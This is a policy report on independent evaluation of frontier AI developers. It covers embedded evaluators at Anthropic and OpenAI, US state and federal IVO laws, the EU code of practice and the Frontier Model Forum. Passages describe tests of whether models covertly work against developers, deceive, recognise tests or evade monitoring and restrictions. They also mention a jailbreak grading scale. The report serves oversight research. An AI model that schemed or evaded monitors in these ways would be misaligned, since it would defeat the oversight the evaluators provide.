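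On the same day, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter asking for evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". They wanted evaluators that are not owned or governed by frontier developers, have no other significant business with them, and take no payment that depends on the findings. Direct payment doesn't break these conditions, since Anthropic could pay Faculty the same amount whatever Faculty finds. A consultancy that helps companies adopt AI would find it harder to meet the condition on other business.

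President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The companies agreed to an external auditor, internal controls and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. The Accord does not clearly specify how the independent reviews should work, RBC-Ukraine notes, so companies can satisfy it in very different ways.

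Anthropic gave more detail about its approach on 15 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that six METR employees now had desks and computers at the company, and that Anthropic was developing three tiers of access for outsiders. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can redact some details. METR, in the top tier, has similar publication rights and access like an employee's.

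SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, started in the lowest tier. It was reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and had already published a pilot review of the previous one. Hugging Face was also in talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying that the assessments support its commitments under the Accord. Each assessor has a separate task:

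- Apollo will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI would notice. It will assess four claims: that training did not encourage such behaviour, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would give it away.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model tries things and receives rewards for success. It also has a preliminary agreement to test OpenAI's monitoring again.
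- Transluce will review the alignment tests that OpenAI runs on models late in training and look for gaps.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will monitor training runs and help to correct unwanted behaviour. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

### How the terms differ

The table compares the known terms. A dash marks a point on which accounts of the agreements give no detail.

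| Evaluator and developer | Staff and duration | Access | Funding | Publication and redaction | Contact with employees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people; Amodei pledged an ongoing arrangement | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, without customer data, privileged legal material or model architecture | METR's own money | Anthropic has no veto; METR can publicly dispute its narrow redactions | Anthropic encourages staff to share information |
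| Faculty (Accenture) at Anthropic | Investment planned over five years | Employee-like access promised in September; more limited than METR's in October | Anthropic | More limited rights than METR's | Direct conversations promised |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | – | One chapter of a risk report | – | Anthropic must approve publication | – |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected models, checkpoints, code, training data and monitoring records | – | Two reports; OpenAI can redact confidential evidence, and Apollo can explain the effect | Only employees OpenAI authorises; Apollo can suggest others |
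| METR at OpenAI | First phase covers one training run | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | METR accepts no payment | OpenAI can redact confidential information | – |
| Transluce at OpenAI | – | Models and safety documents that OpenAI has approved | – | OpenAI can redact confidential information | Approved researchers |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | – | Internal models and signals from training | – | Some findings to be published as work proceeds | Works with OpenAI's researchers |

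Anthropic's agreement with METR comes closest to the September promises. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic withholds the design of its models because METR's evaluators may also work for other companies, but that it will generally try to share the design after internal approval when the stakes justify it. METR has also separated the embedded team from the rest of its staff, so even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's work. This protects Anthropic's secrets but prevents the team from asking most of its colleagues for a second opinion.

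### Seven choices in designing an embedded assessment

In September, before these terms were public, Charnock and colleagues listed seven things that developers and evaluators have to settle: what the evaluators examine, how they gather information, how long they stay, when they come, what rules bind each side, what becomes public, and who must respond to a serious finding.

They recommend starting with three areas that matter when a developer uses AI in its own work. Evaluators would check whether monitoring catches harmful actions by internal agents and whether anyone follows up the alerts. They would test whether agents can get around their restrictions. They would also test models for deception and similar faults at every stage of development, and consider whether current training methods will still work on more capable models. OpenAI's agreements focus on alignment and monitoring, and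 divide this work among four groups. METR has a wider remit at Anthropic, where it can report on the company's overall level of risk, its incidents and its practices.

Evaluators could use the company's infrastructure, read its documents and talk to its people. Charnock and colleagues want them to have the same access as an employee doing similar risk assessments or a senior alignment researcher. They also want evaluators to get anything else they ask for unless the developer gives a specific reason to refuse. METR's arrangement at Anthropic works roughly this way, with everything open in principle except a list of exclusions. Apollo's arrangement at OpenAI instead limits access to particular claims, models and periods that the two sides agree on. If Apollo comes across something worrying in a model outside the agreement, it will have to negotiate for more access.

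An assessment can last for a fixed time, for as long as the work requires, or indefinitely. Charnock and colleagues prefer continuous assessment because models and safeguards change quickly and an evaluator who stays can check whether a repair worked. The summer exercises support both reasons. Two days was too short for the Hugging Face investigation, and METR and Redwood left OpenAI without verifying its patches. If a developer isn't ready for permanent evaluators, Charnock and colleagues would accept regular reviews of flexible length as a temporary measure.

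Evaluations can take place when the developer chooses, on a fixed schedule, in response to events, or when an evaluator arrives unannounced. Charnock and colleagues propose that serious incidents and major changes trigger a targeted investigation even if evaluators are already working inside the company. Evaluators who know the company's systems and already have a contract could start immediately, whereas METR and OpenAI had to arrange the Hugging Face investigation after the attack.

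The evaluator and the developer should agree in advance on access rights, security, the evaluator's independence and legal protection. Developers worry about the law, and one that is being sued may fear that an evaluator's notes will become evidence in court. OpenAI faced this situation in November, when California sued it in the same week that it announced its assessors. The state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". Charnock and colleagues propose clear procedures for cases in which a court compels disclosure, which would reduce the uncertainty but could not guarantee secrecy.

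The public could get nothing, a bare statement that a review took place, a summary or a detailed report. They recommend detailed reports at least every three months, covering the evidence, the limitations and any advice the developer has not yet followed. The developer could redact sensitive information under narrow rules, but the evaluator would keep editorial control and tell readers if a redaction mattered to the conclusions. By this standard, the public summary of the three-week exercise at OpenAI was inadequate, while METR's current terms at Anthropic are close to adequate.

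Charnock and colleagues would also make a senior employee formally accountable for responding to the findings. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or to a body such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The developer would then publish its plans and report on its progress. As the practice matures, evaluators could take especially serious concerns to a government if the company failed to address them. The known terms of the 2026 agreements focus on access and publication, so an evaluator can pressure the company mainly by publishing an embarrassing report. Publication may be too slow if a dangerous model is already running inside the company.

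### What counts as "employee-like" access

Many safety researchers think OpenAI has broken Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two seem able to talk to employees (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). None of them can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be less extensive than the one METR had proposed in October.

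OpenAI responded that there are no standards yet for embedded assessment and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said the assessors had "deep access" to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. The company also said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements because nobody forced OpenAI to make them, and calls the chosen groups credible. But he thinks the agreements clearly fall short of Altman's pledge. He notes that OpenAI tied them to its commitments under the Accord and did not mention the pledge. That reading is persuasive, because the Accord commits OpenAI to much less than the pledge does.

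The rules on conversations could do the most harm. If an employee who is not on the list approaches Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before any substantive discussion, so an employee who wants to report something the company would rather hide is unlikely to approach them. Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This second rule is defensible because employees can be mistaken about work they know only in part. Apollo can also tell readers when OpenAI has refused to confirm something and how the refusal limits its conclusions. METR has proposed private interviews with staff, which would help with the problem the first rule creates without turning every remark into a published finding.

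Three former safety employees whom OpenAI had dismissed said they feared the company was retreating from embedded evaluation. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had seen first-hand what outside evaluators need as the technical contact for two of the evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's statement "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Korbak may resent his former employer, but his description of the limits agrees with Apollo's account of its terms.

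### Who controls what gets published

According to Reuters, both companies sought strict control over publication in private talks. Those talks were changing quickly, and one person familiar with them said that Anthropic's position had shifted by 8 October, a week before the company announced that it would have no veto over METR's findings.

Some of the disagreement is about what "control" means. OpenAI said it did not seek to approve the full text of reports. But developers' existing terms can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent, according to a contract that Reuters saw. If a contract defines confidential information broadly, the company can control the substance of a report without a right to approve it. METR's ability to object publicly to a redaction at Anthropic is therefore valuable. Readers would still not know the hidden information,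 but they would know the evaluator thought it mattered.

The companies have some reason to be cautious. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key that gave access only to publicly available models, and had later probed its systems. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. Still, an evaluator that works with several developers is an attractive target for anyone who wants the developers' secrets. Developers have discussed having their own staff observe the evaluators.

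Anthropic says its rules are stricter for new evaluators because they are still learning how its models operate and building a working relationship with the company. SecureBio also risks publishing information that could help someone make a weapon. But Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the current review, and an evaluator hoping for these may hesitate to make its first report too critical. A fixed date or published criteria for moving up a tier would weaken the incentive to hold back criticism.

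### Whether the evaluators are independent enough

Critics including David Sacks question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, although companies have given it access to models and free use of them. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it can risk losing a developer's goodwill.

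METR's answer deals with money, while Sacks's objection is partly about friendships and shared views, which are harder to rule out in a small field. The best evidence on METR's independence is its published work. In May 2026, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. A captured evaluator would have been unlikely to publish that about such an important part of the company's safety case. Still, METR wrote the review before it had six people working in Anthropic's offices, and daily contact may make criticism harder.

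Goodfire has closer commercial ties to both companies. Anthropic invested $1 million in it in 2025, and OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion in 2026, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, which relays a report in The Information. The investment is tiny compared with Goodfire's $1.25 billion valuation in February 2026. The prospect of a sale matters more, though Goodfire's managers reportedly turned OpenAI down because they expected to earn more by selling their technology to several developers. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks like contract work for OpenAI, which seems right. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it should not count as an independent check on the company.

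The developers also choose all of these evaluators. Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators place examiners inside large banks because the banks understand their own risks better than outsiders do. It admits the parallel is imperfect. A bank cannot pick its examiners or decide which of them may publish, while Anthropic decides who enters each tier. Anthropic also says that a good evaluator should not depend financially on the developer, which is hard to reconcile with paying Accenture directly.

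### What embedded evaluators can do for a release decision

The new agreements mainly cover training and internal use. OpenAI says its first assessments complement its "safety cases", its arguments that training a model is safe enough. METR still tests finished models separately. It published a summary of its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, the day Anthropic launched the model, as it had for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June.

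Evidence from inside the company can nevertheless help evaluators interpret pre-release tests. Suppose a new model rarely lies in Apollo's tests. This could mean that it is honest or that it recognises the tests. Apollo could check the training records for signs that training rewarded deception, and the logs of internal use for lies the model told when it had no reason to suspect a test. Neither source is conclusive, but the low score would be stronger evidence of honesty if Apollo found nothing in either. An evaluator who already knows the company's systems could also start testing the final version sooner.

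However, the schedules don't fit well with releases. At the current pace, Apollo's four months at OpenAI could span two launches, and a quarterly report could appear after the model it describes has gone on sale. An evaluator could privately warn the company much sooner, but could not delay a launch under any of the known terms. No release is known to have changed because of an embedded assessment. The clearest result so far is that OpenAI patched its monitoring.

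Embedded evaluators may be more useful for checking promises to slow down. Charnock and colleagues suggest they could eventually verify whether developers keep commitments about the pace of their work. Outsiders can see whether Anthropic is keeping to its pause on the general release of new advanced models, but they would need access to its internal systems to tell whether it was still training more powerful ones and using them to do its research.

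## Private evaluators required or licensed by law

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI decided which evaluators got access, and on what terms. Several American states and the European Union have begun to take some of these choices away from developers. Under the model lawmakers have in mind, the law requires or licenses private evaluators, and a public authority supervises them. Financial auditing already works this way in the United States, where listed companies hire outside auditors and a board under the Securities and Exchange Commission inspects the auditors' work.

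Independent verification organizations (IVOs), private evaluators that a public authority licenses or designates, would do a similar job for AI. A state can license evaluators without requiring developers to undergo evaluation, but then the evaluators have no guaranteed clients. It can also require evaluation without licensing evaluators, which gives them clients even though no authority has vetted them. No state law enacted by October 2026 both licenses evaluators and requires frontier developers to undergo evaluation.

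Several of these laws also call for audits, which differ from the tests described so far. An auditor checks whether a company has followed a set of rules, mostly by reading documents and questioning staff, and may never send the model a prompt. An audit can therefore show that a developer ran the tests it promised, but not that the model is safe.

### California: a licence without a duty

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. Under the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), California's Government Operations Agency can designate an AI auditor as an IVO if the auditor has shown expertise in assessing AI risks and choosing suitable methods. The agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the application rules and criteria. Applicants must list the benchmarks and methods they intend to use, so the agency will judge the evaluators' own tests instead of prescribing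 one.

An IVO may charge the company it assesses a reasonable market rate, but the fee cannot depend on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending an IVO's designation. These must account for failings such as misrepresentation, conflicts of interest, poor records and cybersecurity lapses.

However, the law expressly lets companies develop, deploy and operate AI systems in California without hiring an IVO, and the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, its author, calls it a voluntary framework. The law's criteria for IVOs refer to systems "in operation", which suggests that legislators were not thinking mainly of unreleased models. Each IVO must report annually on its methods, governance and funding, but the law does not require it to publish its findings about any model.

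Earlier versions of the bill gave companies a stronger reason to take part. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), one version would have had the attorney general designate private bodies, for renewable three-year terms, that could certify models and withdraw the certificates. If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. Legislators dropped this protection, and under the final law an audit is relevant but not conclusive evidence in a lawsuit. The change probably reduces demand for IVOs, but it also removes a danger, because the protection would have given companies a reason to buy certificates from whichever body granted them most easily.

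A companion law, AB 1405, regulates auditors more broadly. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering with the same agency, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit checks the internal controls that a company needs to comply with state law. A laboratory that only tests whether a model can hack would probably not have to register.

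Registration is easier to obtain than designation under SB 813. An auditor pays a fee and describes its services, standards and procedures, but does not have to pass a test of competence. The stricter rules apply once it starts work:

- It cannot audit a system that it helped to design or run.
- It cannot assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had a major role at the company in the work under audit.
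- Its staff cannot negotiate for a job with the company while they are auditing it.
- Its report must list anything it could not assess and any important gaps in its access.

The report goes to the audited company, and there is no general duty to publish it. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the register after giving it a chance to respond or correct the problem. Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's rules on independence and reporting instead, which makes it easier for large accountancy firms to enter the market.

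### Illinois: a duty without a licence

Illinois's SB 315, enacted in July 2026, is the first of these state laws to require outside scrutiny of frontier developers. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, the annual audit is the law's biggest departure from the earlier frontier AI laws in California and New York. The audit requirement applies to developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

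The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each of these developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. From 1 January 2028, each developer must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance.

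The auditor is entitled to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer can, however, require the auditor to read documents on its premises and restrict copying and note-taking. METR and Redwood Research accepted similar conditions at OpenAI, but an Illinois developer cannot refuse the audit. The audit provisions do not name anyone to settle disputes over which materials are necessary.

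Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and explain the redactions as far as it safely can. The developer, not the auditor, decides what to redact within the limits of the law, and can remove trade secrets and material whose release would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

The developer also chooses the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment cannot depend on the audit's result. The auditor needs "demonstrated competence" and experience working with people who understand frontier safety, but no state body licenses auditors. It is unclear whether a firm like Accenture would qualify to audit Anthropic, because a court could count their joint investment as a financial interest.

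The audit's main limitation is that it tests whether a developer complies with its framework, not whether the framework is good enough. If a framework calls for extra safeguards only when a model can design a new pathogen without any human help, a developer that faithfully applies this very high threshold could pass. But if the framework promises outside testing before each launch, a developer that skips the tests breaks the law, and the auditor should report it. Illinois therefore makes voluntary promises enforceable, but developers can respond by promising less.

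Another weakness is that, at the current pace, an annual audit could cover six releases, most of them already on sale. The law does require developers to publish a report by the time of each release, with a summary of the risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A developer can comply by reporting that none did, but buyers and journalists would then know that nobody outside had tested the model.

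### Smaller experiments in other states

Connecticut has gone further than California in rewarding companies that take part. The state's Department of Consumer Protection can approve up to five IVOs for a pilot, according to an analysis by the Connecticut General Assembly (2026), which also describes a required evaluation of the programme. Kalkar and colleagues explain that the IVOs will assess AI systems against risk standards set by the state, and that a company can use a system's verification as "evidentiary support" in civil cases. Taking part is voluntary. With at most five evaluators, the pilot will provide little evidence about competition between them, but it may show whether companies want verification when it helps them in court.

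Virginia has only ordered a study of whether IVOs would be useful. A bill introduced in Ohio in December 2025 would have the attorney general issue voluntary licences and revoke them if an IVO lost its independence or its methods became obsolete. Revoking a licence for obsolete methods is unusual and sensible, because an honest evaluator with an outdated test can still give false reassurance. But the bill would also let each IVO choose which risks to assess, so two licensed bodies could approve the same system after checking it for entirely different risks.

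### Two proposals in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 2 June 2026. Under the draft, CAISI would license IVOs to carry out mandatory audits of frontier developers every six months. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the draft would also override some state AI laws and protect IVOs from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct.

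That immunity is useful because a developer with a large legal budget could otherwise sue an evaluator over a damaging report. But it would also protect a careless evaluator from lawsuits by the people its mistake had harmed. The main penalty for carelessness would then be losing the licence, so the scheme would depend heavily on how closely CAISI monitors evaluators.

The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that developers would have to publish safety reports before releasing new frontier models and would face a civil penalty of $1 million per violation. It also reports industry complaints about an "aggressive auditing regime". A company with $5 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million in less than two hours, so the fine alone would hardly deter the largest developers.

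Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues turned part of the draft into a bill, the FRONTIER Act (also called the FRONTIER AI Act). They introduced it on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9925, and the House referred it to its energy and science committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). In October, Kalkar and colleagues still listed the bill as introduced and the earlier text as a discussion draft, so neither is binding.

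According to BillTrack50's summary, the bill would require annual independent audits of whether large frontier developers comply with their own frameworks, much as in Illinois. Licensed IVOs would also assess whether the frameworks of "very large" developers adequately reduce catastrophic risks. Kalkar and colleagues put these assessments at two a year. The IVOs would therefore have to decide whether a framework is adequate, which an Illinois auditor can avoid doing, and this would take far more technical judgment.

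The FRONTIER Act would also give the commerce secretary emergency authority to suspend or limit a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, according to PolicyRisk. Unlike the export controls on Anthropic's models, this power would rest on a stated danger. An IVO could not block a release itself, but its findings could supply some of the evidence of that danger.

A federal law would not necessarily end the Illinois audits. Illinois lets a developer comply by following a federal law instead, but only if the state has designated that law as equivalent and it requires audits at least as strict. If Congress overrode the state law directly, however, a weaker federal audit could replace the Illinois one.

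### The European code and the Commission's powers

The European Union has gone furthest in tying outside evaluation to model releases. Its AI Act requires developers to evaluate general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", meaning the most capable models, whose failures could cause large-scale harm. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet this requirement. Signing it is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must still meet the Act's requirements another way.

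Developers that sign the code must assess systemic risks before they put a model on the market, and must have qualified independent evaluators test it in addition to their own staff. The code allows two exceptions. A developer does not need independent evaluators if the new model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already gone through the process. It also does not need them if it searched early and could not find a qualified one, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

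Both exceptions are reasonable but open to abuse. Retesting every minor update would waste scarce evaluators' time. But a developer might call a model "similarly safe" because its own tests missed a new danger, which is the kind of mistake outside evaluators should catch. The second exception avoids giving a few evaluators a veto over every launch, but it will apply most often while qualified evaluators are rare.

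Under the code, at least 20 business days is adequate for most evaluations, but this is guidance rather than a fixed minimum. A developer that gives outside evaluators only a week would have to explain why that was enough.

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024) describes the powers the Act provides. The Commission's AI Office can demand information and evaluate a model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so. It can then request safety measures, remove a model from the market or, in extreme cases, fine the developer. A private evaluator appointed this way works for the regulator, which solves the problem of the developer choosing its own examiner.

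Under these powers, developers still decide when to launch a model and do not need a licence to do so, but the Commission can intervene if it finds a problem with a model on the European market. The threat of withdrawal may make developers more careful before release, but a recall cannot undo harm that has already happened or retrieve copies of an open model.

### Which schemes act before a release

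| Scheme | Status in late 2026 | Required before a release | Periodic or later checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Law; designation rules due by 1 January 2028 | Nothing | IVOs report yearly on their own methods and funding |
| California AB 1405 | Law; auditors must register from 2029 | Nothing | Sets rules for audits of compliance with state law |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law; audits begin in 2028 | Developer's own report, at the latest on release | Annual compliance audit |
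| Connecticut pilot | Law; up to five IVOs | Nothing | Voluntary verification of AI systems |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft | Developer's safety report | Audits every six months by licensed IVOs |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill, still at the introductory stage in October | Developer's own report | Annual audit; IVO assessments of the largest developers |
| EU code of practice | Published in 2025; Commission enforces the underlying duties since August 2026 | Independent external evaluation, with two exceptions | Commission can evaluate models and order their withdrawal |

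Among these schemes, only the European code calls for outside testing of a model before its release. The American laws and bills mostly provide for periodic audits of the company, on a schedule unrelated to its releases. Such an audit can still influence the next release if the auditor finds, for example, that staff skipped a safety test to meet a deadline. But it will not give the developer new information about a model that is about to be released.

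### The case for a supervised market

The main argument for private evaluators is capacity. CAISI struggles to compete with industry salaries, while a private firm can charge enough to match them. A legal requirement for evaluations also gives evaluators a reason to invest, because they can expect clients every year instead of waiting for invitations. Fathom (2026), an organisation that promotes IVOs, welcomed the FRONTIER Act as a way to build a "competitive marketplace of independent verifiers". Fathom's survey found that 67% of Americans had a positive impression of IVOs. The survey is weak evidence for any particular scheme, since few respondents can have dealt with an IVO.

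Private evaluators can also specialise. Kalkar and colleagues want each designation to cover a defined kind of work, so that an expert on AI tutors in classrooms could not certify a model's cyber abilities. When a job needs several skills, qualified firms could work together under one lead organisation that stays accountable for the result. A single government laboratory would have to keep all these specialists on its staff or borrow them from other agencies.

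Supporters also value the ability to revoke a licence. If a national institute does poor work, a government can replace its director or reorganise it, but the government may have nobody else to run the tests in the meantime. With several IVOs, a regulator could suspend one and send its clients to another. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that the regulator check a random sample of each IVO's work, along with important cases and any that attract credible complaints. An IVO would have to redo unsupported analysis at its own expense, and it could not take new clients after serious or repeated failures.

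This threat is credible only if there are enough evaluators. A regulator with only two qualified IVOs would hesitate to suspend one just before several launches. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors seem to have anticipated the problem, since PolicyRisk notes that the Government Accountability Office would monitor the market's capacity.

### Lenient evaluators

Competition can also make evaluators worse. A developer that chooses its own evaluator can reward a lenient one by hiring it again, as banks did with credit-rating agencies before 2008. California and Illinois forbid fees that depend on the result, but neither requires a developer to rehire an evaluator that criticised it.

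A hypothetical example shows how closely a regulator must supervise evaluators. Suppose a lenient report raises an evaluator's chance of keeping a $10 million contract from 50% to 90%, which makes leniency worth $4 million. If the evaluator's licence is worth $50 million, the regulator must catch more than 8% of lenient reports and revoke the licence each time for honesty to be more profitable. The incentive to be lenient is strong in the actual market because there are few frontier developers, and losing one could cost an evaluator much of its income.

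Reputation alone may not keep evaluators strict. METR can publish criticism partly because its credibility is its main asset, but the rating agencies had reputations to protect too, and buyers could not easily tell a careful rating from a generous one. Kalkar and colleagues would also stop IVOs from selling advice to the companies they evaluate, as American law already restricts what financial auditors may sell to their clients. The more effective remedy, which none of the state laws adopts, is to have someone other than the developer choose the evaluator, for instance through a common fund that pays evaluators and assigns their work.

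### Too few evaluators and too few standards

There are few qualified evaluators, and many have worked at frontier developers or under contract to them. Kalkar and colleagues cite research that describes "cultural or social entanglement" between the two groups, which often share friends and assumptions about which risks matter. A licence cannot remove those assumptions, and rules on conflicts of interest can make the shortage worse, since excluding recent employees also excludes many of the people who know how the systems work.

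California's legislators faced this trade-off with AB 1405. An earlier version would have barred auditors from taking a job with an audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final law bars them from discussing a job with the company only while they are working on the audit. This makes auditing a more attractive career, but it gives an auditor who hopes to join the company next year a reason to be lenient.

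More training would help in the long run. Kalkar and colleagues propose giving evaluators certificates that they must renew and testing their skill, sometimes with tests hidden among ordinary cases, as forensic laboratories do with their analysts. They acknowledge that the institutions to run such a system do not exist yet. Illinois developers will need auditors in 2028 even if the system is not in place by then.

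Illinois refers auditors to "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", and AB 1405 directs them to use recognised industry standards where appropriate ones exist. Many dangerous capabilities have no such standards, so two competent evaluators could reach opposite conclusions without either breaking the law.

Paskov and colleagues set out four qualities that an evaluation standard should protect. A test has internal validity if its result is true of the test setting and not an accident of wording or too few trials. It has external validity if the result also predicts behaviour elsewhere. They argue that Meta's safety tests of Llama 3 lacked external validity because Meta tested whether the model would comply with harmful requests but did not account for users cheaply removing its safeguards. A test is reproducible if another team can get the same result under the same conditions,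 and portable if that team can run it on its own equipment.

They warn that fixed standards could do harm in a field that changes this quickly, and propose a permanent European taskforce of independent researchers to keep the standards current. Kalkar and colleagues similarly argue for introducing duties in stages, as reliable methods become available. Until then, an IVO would have to disclose when no reliable method exists, and "insufficient evidence" would be a legitimate finding. This finding would stop a developer from passing by withholding information, but only if the regulator or the public treated it as a reason for concern.

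Weak standards harm a compliance audit less than a judgment about safety. An accountant with some technical help can establish whether a developer ran the five tests it promised and whether the right executive signed off on the results. Judging whether those five tests were enough is much harder. Illinois' narrow duty is therefore more realistic for 2028 than the FRONTIER Act's broader one, although the FRONTIER Act addresses the more important question.

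### Whose questions the evaluations answer

Kalkar and colleagues argue more broadly that these schemes mostly address frontier developers' questions, such as whether a model has a dangerous ability and whether its safeguards hold. But companies that use AI need to know whether a tool is reliable in their work, how it affects staff and customers, and who is accountable when it fails. In one survey they cite, 91% of North American respondents said their organisations used AI in at least one business function.

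The same model can pose very different risks in different uses. A company might use it to draft emails and to screen job applicants, and only the second may need independent evaluation. A finding about the model before release cannot establish whether the screening is fair, because fairness depends on the company's instructions, its data and what its managers do with the results. Kalkar and colleagues therefore want each finding to apply only to a particular version, use and setting.

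Kalkar and colleagues also object to the high threshold for harm. The Illinois law, the federal bills and a draft that Anthropic circulated in Congress all focus on catastrophic risks. The Anthropic draft would have the government act only on an imminent danger of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The harm from a model that wrongly denied benefits to thousands of people could fall well below that threshold. Kalkar and colleagues fear that public money and scarce talent will produce evaluators who are good at answering developers' questions but have little to offer a hospital or a school.

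The complaint fairly describes the American federal proposals and Illinois. It is less fair to Connecticut, whose pilot concerns AI systems and risks set by the state, or to SB 813, which covers AI systems as well as models. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that specialise in evaluating AI, so they have an interest in a wider market for evaluation.

There is still good reason to examine the developer first, because a dangerous ability in a frontier model reaches every company that uses it, and a hospital cannot test for such an ability or fix it. The developer's questions are mostly the right ones for a release decision, while the hospital's usually need answers later, when it knows how it will use the model.

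The two kinds of evaluation also depend on each other, because developers know how they built a model and what their tests found, while the companies that use it know what happens in practice. When auditors in Michigan examined the state's automated unemployment system, the outside company that had built it failed to provide complete and timely data. Kalkar and colleagues would require developers to share such information with IVOs that evaluate deployed systems, under the same security rules as for frontier evaluations. A hospital's evaluator could then start from the evidence gathered before release instead of repeating the work without the developer's help.

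## Bodies run in common and pooled funds

Under the state laws, a developer still picks its own evaluator and pays it. One way to change that is to run evaluators jointly or pool the money that pays them. Developers and evaluators already run several joint bodies, but none examines unreleased frontier models itself. Researchers have proposed a consortium that would organise such tests and a fund that would pay for them. The best evidence about whether either would work comes from other industries.

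### The developers' association

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. According to the Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025), one executive from each of the six companies sits on its board. A new member must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, has a record of safety and intends to contribute. Neither xAI nor any Chinese developer was a member at the time.

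The Frontier Model Forum took in $3 million in fiscal 2025, less than a third of what Congress gave CAISI. That is enough for working groups and publications but not for a laboratory, and the Forum's annual report mentions no model tests of its own. Its *Publications* page lists 18 short briefs and five technical reports up to July 2026. One brief sorts information from biology tests into what the public may see, what only trusted experts should see, and what the developer should keep private. A shared host would need a rule like this before its first test, because otherwise the parties would argue about publication after they knew the result. But the Forum presents its guidance on outside assessment as an account of members' practices "rather than prescribed standards", so members can depart from it without breaking a rule.

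In late 2026 the Forum drafted a common scale for jailbreaks. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* explains that the scale gives each jailbreak four scores from zero to three, for how much it adds to what an attacker could already do, how many kinds of cyberattack it works for, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to discover. The first score counts most, and its baseline moves as models improve, so a zero in 2026 may not mean the same as a zero in 2028. The Forum invited comments until 21 December and advised people not to rely on the draft.

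Members also agreed in March 2025 to tell one another about ways to bypass safeguards, attempts to steal or tamper with models, and abilities that could cause large-scale harm. A developer warned about a dangerous ability could test its own next model for it. This is the closest the Forum comes to sharing test results before a release, but outsiders cannot tell whether a warning has ever affected a release.

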